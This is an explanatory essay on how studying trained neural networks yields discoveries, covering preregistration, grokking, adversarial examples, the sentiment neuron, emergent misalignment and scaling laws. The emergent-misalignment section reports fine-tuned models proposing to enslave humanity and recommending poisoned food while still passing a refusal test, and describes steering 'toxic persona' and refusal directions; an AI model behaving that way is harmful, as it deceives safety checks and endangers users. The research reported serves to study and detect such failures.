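# How the study of trained neural networks leads to scientific discoveries

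## What a trained network leaves to study, and what counts as a discovery

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly running the function on examples and adjusting them slightly to reduce its errors. The people who build a network therefore know how it was trained and the value of every weight, but they usually don't know how it does what it does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare their position to that of a physicist studying the weather, except that people studying a network can measure everything in it exactly.

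Researchers have learned much of what they know about neural networks by studying trained networks or the records of their training. Well-known discoveries made this way include scaling laws (fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data and computation), grokking (a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training examples) and induction heads (small components of language models that continue a repeated pattern).

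### Training and what remains of it

Take a language model, a network that predicts text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". The network receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the number that training reduces, and for a language model it measures how badly the network predicts. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T, with θ standing for all the weights together,

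L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

If the network gave probability one half to the token that in fact came next, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At one in a hundred it adds 4.6. After each batch of text the program works out the gradient ∇L, which holds for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a small step η the other way:

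θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Practical training programs use refined versions of this rule. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds generally end with different weights.

Training leaves behind the final weights and whatever else the team chose to save. Most teams log the loss during training, which gives a loss curve, and they often keep a second curve for held-out examples that the network never trained on. If the training loss falls while the held-out loss stays high, the network has memorised its examples without learning a rule that covers new ones. Some teams also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

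Activations are the values that units inside the network take on a given input. They don't need to be saved, because anyone with the weights can run the network again at little cost and record them, along with its outputs. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) ran a Google language model of about 31 billion weights on 4,800 short puzzles and recorded 62 lists of 5,376 numbers for each puzzle, at a reported cloud cost of 58 cents. Twenty repeat runs matched bit for bit.

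However, a researcher who has only the final weights cannot tell whether an ability appeared early or late in training, or gradually or suddenly.

### The parts of a transformer, and two tools for studying them

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

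h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on and copies information from them in those proportions. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to the place where the verb comes. Because every part adds its contribution to the same vector, researchers can pull the sum apart and study one contribution at a time.

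A neuron, a single unit of the network, is often a poor thing to study because it may respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in the space of its activations. In some chat models, for example, one direction is associated with refusing a request, and pushing the activations along it makes refusal more likely. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the concept and changing that activation changes the behaviour. They add that finding one such direction does not show that it is the only way the network represents refusal.

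A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the standard small example. After the sequence ABABA, a language model predicts B because attention heads acting together find an earlier A and copy the token that followed it.

Two common tools are probes and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property out of the activations, such as whether the current word is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Ablation tests what the network uses. The researcher removes or neutralises a part, for example by setting one head's output to zero, and checks whether the model still continues ABABA with B.

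### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

In the study of neural networks, "post-hoc" usually means after training. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) uses the word for explanations computed after training, as opposed to intrinsic explanations, which come with models designed to be readable. A small decision tree is one such model.

Statisticians also use "post hoc" to mean after the results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different networks, labels an analysis post hoc if the researchers saw the results before they formulated the hypothesis. In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term "HARKing", for "hypothesizing after results are known", to describe passing off such a hypothesis as a prediction.

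Post-hoc analysis is the study of a network, or of the records of its training, after the training run. An after-the-fact hypothesis is one formed after seeing the data. Either can occur without the other. Sion's experiment, for example, was a post-hoc analysis whose main hypothesis came first. He studied a finished model with frozen weights, which had to choose between two routes through a small graph. He tested whether the model's activations just before the choice carried information about the route it would reject. He trained a probe on one set of puzzles, fixed the pass mark, and sealed a second set for a single use. The probe scored only if it identified the right state on the rejected route in both of two matched puzzles. Picking at random among six candidates would succeed about 2.8% of the time. On the sealed set, the probe succeeded 2.0% of the time, while a baseline that used only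 simple features of the puzzle text and the model's choice succeeded 19.5% of the time. Sion had already seen the probe do badly on the practice puzzles, but he kept to the plan. He labelled his later attempts to explain the failure as exploratory.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a typical form of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) in machine learning. Without needing to look inside a network, a team tries several ideas on a benchmark, publishes the one that scored best, and then explains why it was bound to do so.

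Confusing the two meanings leads to two opposite mistakes. A critic who hears "post-hoc" may dismiss a finding as a story fitted to the facts, even though the researchers fixed their prediction before measuring anything. People who work on networks are probably more tempted to assume that a hypothesis is safe because the measurement is exact. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, none of them connected with a given behaviour, and a researcher tests each for a connection at the usual 5% level. About 50 will pass by chance. Measuring those 50 more precisely on the same inputs does not help, because the researcher selected them for their chance results on those inputs. Kerr complained that HARKing "translates Type 1 errors into theory", where a Type 1 error is a false alarm like these 50.

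Fresh data solves this problem, and it is often easier to get when studying networks than in psychology. New inputs are enough to test a claim about one particular network, but a claim about what training tends to produce needs new training runs. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, the researchers trained networks from three extra seeds and left them unexamined, to test predictions they had already registered.

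### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Exploratory work looks for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, while confirmatory work tests a hypothesis, stated beforehand, on fresh data. The statistician John Tukey coined the term "exploratory data analysis" to mark the difference. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), the understanding was that nobody should take a promising exploratory result seriously as science until later studies confirmed it.

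Researchers can make the boundary visible by preregistering, that is, by depositing their hypotheses and methods with a time stamp before they see the data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that exploratory work has no need of this, since its purpose is to supply the hypotheses. Preregistration also leaves honest untidiness on the record. For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, the researchers committed their first plan before training any model and amended it seven minutes later, after two brief trial runs. A reader can see the change and judge whether it matters. (It looks harmless: it limited one selection rule to the training methods for which the rule made sense.)

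Most research on neural networks has no such record. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory but is presented as confirmatory. In a typical paper, the same people design a method and the experiments in which it wins. Herrmann and colleagues want more exploration that aims at understanding, and the examples they admire include the 2021 paper by Power and colleagues that introduced grokking. They also think exploratory and confirmatory work are the ends of a continuum. That seems right, and it is one reason a published paper is weak evidence of how much of a discovery its authors planned. Another is that reviewers reward tests and improvements, so a paper may present a finding that came from open-ended exploration as the answer to a question posed in advance.

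Unplanned observation means noticing something the study was not designed to look for, which can happen even during a strict confirmatory test. It differs from exploration, which can be thoroughly planned. If a team spends a year searching networks for structure, any structure it finds is not an accident, even if nobody predicted its form.

### What a discovery can be, and what it can be about

Some discoveries are phenomena that nobody had described before. Grokking is one, and confirming it mainly takes repetition, in other runs and by other people. A quantitative regularity goes further by predicting amounts. A scaling law predicts the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet, so training the model and measuring its loss can show the prediction to be wrong.

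A mechanism is an account of which parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. Establishing one requires the most evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several steps that people tend to conflate. Showing that information is present does not establish that the network uses it, showing that a part matters does not establish what it does, and knowing what each part does does not establish how the parts depend on one another. The paper illustrates the second point with birdsong. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers, which suggests that the sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream. Somewhat similarly, when a researcher removes an attention head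 from a network, later components partly compensate for it. An ablation therefore measures the effect of losing the part combined with the response of other components.

Researchers disagree about how complete an account must be to count as a mechanism. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a strict definition that requires the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet this definition, because they do not explain how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern.

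All the examples so far are discoveries about networks. But a network trained on chess games or protein sequences may have picked up regularities that no human has described, and a researcher who extracts one could learn something about chess or proteins. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) states that this requires both the model and the later analysis of it to capture the process that generated the data. If the network learned a shortcut instead, an accurate account of the network would still be wrong about the world. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about its domain, which researchers must then test with experiments or data from outside the model.

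### Three findings compared

Scaling laws, grokking and induction heads all came out of trained networks, yet none came purely from inspecting one finished model.

| Finding | Kind of discovery | What researchers examined | Did they seek it? | What work followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Quantitative regularity | Losses from a planned series of runs that varied model size, data and computation | Yes | New series of runs that revised the formulas; use in planning larger models |
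| Grokking | Phenomenon | The log of a run left on too long | No | Repetition in other settings; dissection of a small network to find the mechanism |
| Induction heads | Mechanism | Small trained transformers, then checkpoints of these and larger models | In part | Ablations and changes to training, to test their role in in-context learning |

In-context learning, in the last row, means that a model predicts better as it reads more of the preceding text, with no change to its weights. The row is marked "In part" because the researchers had planned to search for mechanisms in small transformers but had no hypothesis that named the one they found, so the result was exploratory. The grokking log came from a network so small that leaving it running took almost no compute. A final checkpoint from the same run would have shown that the network gave correct answers, but not that it had failed to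 do so for most of its training.

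## Case reports: findings nobody was looking for

In medicine, a case report describes a single patient whose illness took an unexpected course. Neural network research has a rough equivalent, in which a team working on one problem notices a network doing something they weren't looking for, checks that the effect is real, and publishes it. Four such reports, on grokking, adversarial examples, the sentiment neuron and emergent misalignment, each started a line of research. The evidence that the finding was unplanned is much stronger for some of these reports than for others.

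### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI studied how a small network learns arithmetic from examples. The examples came from tables of simple operations, such as division modulo 97. This is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The division table has 9,312 entries (97 values for the first number times 96 for the second, which cannot be zero). They trained a two-layer transformer on a random half of the entries and held back the other half for validation. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 follows 4, so it could learn about the numbers only from the equations they appeared in.

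The network got nearly all of the training half of the data right within 1,000 steps. It did little better than guessing on the held-out half for about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of that half right. Its validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000. Engineers usually stop a run when the validation loss rises like this.

The paper begins by proposing to study generalisation on small artificial datasets, which suggests the work was planned. The story of the accident comes from two magazine articles, which tell it differently. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* draws on a talk that the team leader, Alethea Power, gave in September 2022. The person training the network went on vacation and forgot to stop the run, and automatic tests alerted the rest of the team to the jump in accuracy. "And by lucky, I mean forgetful," Power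 told her audience. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) mentions no vacation and instead names Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, who wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. They accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours and found the result themselves when they came back.

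The two accounts may well describe one event, with Burda or Edwards as the forgetful colleague, but they disagree about who noticed. In both, someone let the training run on by mistake, and the team learned of the result from the network's answers to sums outside the training set. The training loss would not have shown it, since it had been close to zero from early in the run.

The team then produced the effect on purpose. They tested a dozen operations, usually with three seeds for each amount of training data, and tried several training methods. The long delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to succeed. With more examples, training and validation accuracy rose roughly together. For one table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, the network trained on roughly 25 to 30% of the entries. In that range, removing one percentage point lengthened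 the median time to success by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long.

Weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the other settings the team tried. The well-known graph with the million-step delay is a deliberate and rather extreme repeat of the accident. For that run, the team trained without weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

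Other groups asked whether grokking happened only on toy problems. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in networks that worked on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Being able to induce and eliminate grokking is better evidence of understanding its cause than finding another example would have been. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are statistical methods that don't use neural networks. Other researchers analyzed the inner workings of a small network to find out how it did arithmetic.

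Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* describes two further projects. Irina Rish's team in Montreal found that the training loss oscillated early in runs that later grokked, which might let people stop runs that won't grok sooner. Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and his colleagues at Rice University looked for grokking in networks trained on common image collections. Nobody had seen it there with the standard test images, but it appeared when the team tested the networks on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to see.

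### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples became widely known almost a decade before grokking did. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined what individual units in trained image classifiers represent, and how stable a network's answer is when the image changes slightly. They found that random combinations of units were about as meaningful as single units. It was natural to expect that a change too small to see would not affect the network's answer.

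To look for such changes, they turned the usual training procedure around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Szegedy and colleagues held the weights fixed and adjusted the image. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for a change r that made

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

as small as possible. The first term penalises large changes, the second falls as the network comes to favour the wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. The search kept succeeding, with changes that were hard or impossible to see. In one well-known case, the network classified a slightly altered school bus as an ostrich.

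The researchers showed the altered images to other networks, some with a different design and some trained on different images. Many of the images fooled those networks too, which suggests that the search had not just found random flaws in one network. When random noise made handwritten digits hard to read, a network was still right about half the time, but much smaller adversarial changes made it wrong every time. The researchers said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

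Szegedy described the history in Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*. He discovered adversarial examples in 2011 but set them aside for almost two years because he was "too lazy" to write them up. He and his manager thought of a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but never wrote it. Then Wojciech Zaremba suggested a joint paper on various curious properties of networks. Several would-be contributors dropped out, so most of the remaining material was about adversarial examples.

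The interview explains the vague title and the delay. It leaves open what Szegedy was trying to do in 2011, so this case is the weakest evidence of an accidental discovery among the four. This discovery also depended least on record-keeping, because the search needs only a trained network and an image. Anyone with a trained classifier could have made the discovery, and skeptics could repeat it.

Some researchers were already looking for such mistakes. In his slides on the insecurity of machine learning, Carlini (2018) lists Szegedy's paper beside another from 2013, by Biggio and colleagues, which has "evasion attacks" in its title. Goodfellow (2018), one of Szegedy's co-authors, recalls that Szegedy's paper first made deep learning researchers notice surprising mistakes outside their usual test conditions. Those conditions assume that test examples are drawn independently from the same source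 as the training examples. An attacker can instead search for one input that causes a mistake and send it repeatedly.

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) argues that a network fooled by an altered image is doing "exactly what it's designed to do". Ten million training images are very few compared with the number of dimensions an image has, so every training image has a large gap around it, and training doesn't push the network to behave smoothly inside the gaps. This is a fair point about training, and it makes the behaviour less mysterious, though no less important. But it doesn't explain why one altered image should fool several different networks.

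Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that does. Early attempts had blamed overfitting and the networks' nonlinearity. They argued that the networks are too linear. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs xᵢ, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. If every input moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by

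ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

Each contribution is tiny, but an image has many inputs. With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε of 0.005, the total rises by 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by less than 0.02, which fits the earlier comparison with noise. The researchers used this explanation to develop a fast way to make adversarial examples. When they added such examples to the training data of a network that reads handwritten digits, the network made fewer mistakes on ordinary digits too.

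### The sentiment neuron

When Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever wrote *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), networks trained on unlabelled text were doing poorly at tasks such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The researchers suspected that part of the problem was the choice of text, since a network trained only on novels may not learn what matters in a product review. They therefore trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). They used a recurrent network, an older design that processes text in order and carries forward a running summary, here held in 4,096 units. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

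They then trained a simple classifier on labelled reviews, using the 4,096 values as input. As they had hoped, it beat the previous best on a standard set of sentences from film reviews, scoring 91.8% against 90.2%.

The surprise was in the classifier's weights. To train it, the researchers had minimised

classification loss + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the weight on unit i and λ is a constant. The second term, an L1 penalty, makes every nonzero weight costly, so the classifier drops units that add little. They chose it because it worked better when labelled examples were scarce. In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team recalls noticing that the classifier used "surprisingly few" units, and then finding that one of them tracked sentiment closely. They write that they were "very surprised" that the model had learned an interpretable feature at all. With the more usual penalty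 on squared weights, the classifier would probably have spread its weight over more units, and the pattern would have been easier to miss.

To test the unit, the researchers classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative using only a threshold on its value. This classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. They also fixed the unit's value while the network was generating text. The network produced favourable reviews ("Best hammock ever!") at one extreme and complaints at the other. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, which the researchers thought might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

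Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) urges caution about this conclusion. With the unit removed, a classifier that used the remaining units did only slightly worse, and sometimes better. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units could also outperform the sentiment neuron.

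The two sets of results are compatible. One unit can score nearly as well as all 4,096 even if the others carry much of the same information. The later work therefore undermines the claim that the network stored sentiment in one place, but not the observation that one unit was enough to read sentiment and to influence the text. It is still unclear why training produced such a unit. Radford and colleagues guessed that sentiment helps a network predict the rest of a review, and that the structure of their network may have encouraged single units to represent single concepts.

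### Emergent misalignment

In 2024, Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was studying whether language models can describe their own behaviour. Its researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that they first fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The models then described their decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although words like "risk" appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

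For the next experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data identified the code as unsafe. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code. When asked for ratings from 1 to 100, it rated the security of its code at 15 and its own alignment at 40, where alignment means how well its behaviour accords with human values.

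That answer made them suspicious. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, mentioned it to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. When they asked it harmless questions instead, it proposed enslaving humanity and recommended poisoned muffins to someone tired of her husband. Betley calls it "a totally accidental finding". The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

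A common safety test asks a model for something dangerous and counts refusals, and on the napalm question this model looked safe. In its review of later work, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also distinguishes the effect from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a model loses its tendency to refuse. The team found the problem by asking the model about itself, which they did because of their earlier project. A team interested only in code security would have had no reason to ask.

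The models fine-tuned on insecure code gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without that fine-tuning almost never did. On innocuous questions such as "What's your wish?", the insecure-code models also gave malicious answers much more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked it for code. Models from other developers showed it too, as did a model fine-tuned on numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

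These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that fine-tuning on any narrow task makes a model misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the insecure-code result, then created question-and-answer datasets in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each area had three versions, with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and the researchers used three seeds for each version. Models fine-tuned on correct answers stayed aligned, while wrong answers made models broadly misaligned in every area, so the cause was the wrong content rather than fine-tuning itself. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones.

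The same team looked for a cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in this case 2.1 million features. On 44 test questions, they compared each feature's average activation before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept 1,000 candidates with large increases. They then steered the model with each candidate, which means adding a multiple of that feature's direction d to the activations h:

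h ← h + αd.

Ten features stood out because adding any one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The most effective feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many such characters from its original training text. A nasty character is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character reduces the loss during fine-tuning, but it also brings out the rest of the character's personality. The visible reasoning of some models offers limited support for this explanation. After being rewarded for wrong answers, these models sometimes referred to themselves as, for instance, a "bad boy persona".

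The choice of features is somewhat circular, since the team selected them for their effect on the same questions they used to report that effect. However, the features worked in several different misaligned models, and steering also changed behaviour on a broader set of questions. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. In the insecure-code model, only 35 steps of training on secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment, and the same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misalignment. The researchers note that their search was easy because they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

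By 2026 the persona account had support from outside OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in previously well-behaved models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

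Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress how much emergent misalignment varies from one question to the next. Some of this variation seems to predate the fine-tuning, since the original model's activations on a question helped predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well with less general harm, but found no strong example.

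### What one case can establish

A single well-checked case can refute a claim that something never happens. Before grokking was discovered, an engineer could reasonably believe that a network which had memorised its training examples but failed on new ones would not improve with more training. One run was enough to show that this is sometimes false.

These findings don't show how common the effects are. The 20% and 5.9% rates for emergent misalignment differ because they were measured on different questions, and neither is the rate at which fine-tuned models misbehave in ordinary use. In the grokking graph, the network took a thousand times longer to generalise than to memorise, but the researchers had picked conditions that made the delay long, so the graph doesn't show how long the delay usually is.

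A case report is also poor evidence of cause. The people who find an effect usually propose an explanation afterward, and it has to fit only one case. The early explanations of adversarial examples were reasonable, but Goodfellow and colleagues had grounds to argue for nearly the opposite. The evidence for the persona account of emergent misalignment comes from experiments that researchers designed to explain the effect after it was known.

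It is hard to learn from published cases how often accidents come to nothing. The network that Power and colleagues trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 did not generalise within the usual 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. If someone had forgotten to stop that run, the team might well have returned to a network that had still only memorised its training data, and nobody would have given a talk about it. Even a real discovery can go unpublished. Szegedy had his for almost two years, and it came out when it did because a colleague wanted material for a joint paper. Nobody knows how many similar findings remain unpublished.

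## Comparing many training runs: scaling laws

A single training run can show that an effect exists, but measuring how the effect depends on network size or the amount of data takes many runs. Researchers train networks that differ in size, data or both, record the loss each one reaches, and fit a formula to the results.

### From learning curves to power laws

In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs wanted to weed out poor classifiers without training each one on a whole database. They trained on small samples and fitted

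error = a + b/Dᶜ,

where D is the number of training examples and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They could then estimate the error on the full database from the curve. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained simple programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text. Accuracy was still rising at the end.

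The term b/Dᶜ is a power law. Multiplying D by ten divides the term by the same factor however large D is, so the term is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found such lines in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Theory had led people to expect 0.5 or more. Switching to a better network design lowered the line but didn't seem to make it steeper.

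The best-known scaling laws come from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. These sizes exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors, and this exclusion later proved important. For models with plenty of data, trained until they had almost stopped improving, they fitted

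L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³,

where N is the number of weights. For large models with limited data, they fitted

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095, with D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens.

Doubling the size of a model therefore multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so a loss of 3.00 would fall to about 2.85. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

The network's shape affected the loss far less than its size did. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of weights. The seed also had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varied by roughly 0.02 between seeds. This is partly why scaling studies can usually use one run per setting, while the grokking team needed several.

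Their most influential result was about how to spend a fixed amount of computation. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations, so at a given cost a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the data. With ten times the computation, a developer should train a model about five times as large on not quite twice as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

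Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a large model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above its eventual level. A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this appears to contradict the scaling exponents, because the exponent for data, 0.095, is larger than the exponent for size, 0.076, which might suggest adding data instead. But those exponents describe training that continues until the model stops improving.

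Developers followed the advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

DeepMind then repeated the exercise with larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways:

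- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and found the lowest loss that any run had reached for each amount of computation. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses for each budget formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size. It grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs. In this formula, the best size grew as C^0.46.

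The formula was

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word. The other terms are the costs of having a finite model and finite data.

For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. For Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Compared with the first model, Gopher's larger size lowers the predicted loss by about 0.03, but its smaller amount of training data raises it by about 0.09.

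To find the best size for a budget, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. This happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

and it follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, the exponent is near one half, and size and data should grow at about the same rate. Ten times the computation should buy a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as many tokens.

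Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test documents, and it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on a set of exams in 57 subjects. This was a confirmatory test of what the 400 exploratory runs had suggested, on a model several times larger than any used for the fit.

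The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), which lowered the loss by itself in smaller trials. The team also notes that they had only these two comparable runs at full scale. They made a cleaner comparison with roughly a six-hundredth of the computation, training one model of the size they recommended and another of the size Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended. Their model, with 2.8 billion weights rather than 4.7 billion, finished with the lower loss.

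### Why the two studies disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 lead to very different model sizes after a few increases in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, the step size η in the training rule. Engineers usually raise it from near zero at the start of training (warmup) and then lower it gradually (decay). Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, designed for about 130 billion tokens. A run measured early in that schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than it would have been with a schedule designed for a short run.

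It was a plausible explanation, and two groups found that it was mostly wrong.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first approximated Kaplan and colleagues' setup and got an exponent close to 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured before a correction for batch size (the amount of text per weight update) reduced it to 0.73. They then corrected one suspected cause of the discrepancy at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

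| Setup in Porian and colleagues | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so the small models had to train past their ideal stopping point to finish it. This made it look as if small compute budgets needed more data than they did. The original batch size was also too large for small models, which were trained for only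 a few hundred updates.

Decay lowered the loss at every scale, so it hardly changed which model size was best. The last row of the table shows that the Chinchilla exponent can be reached without decay.

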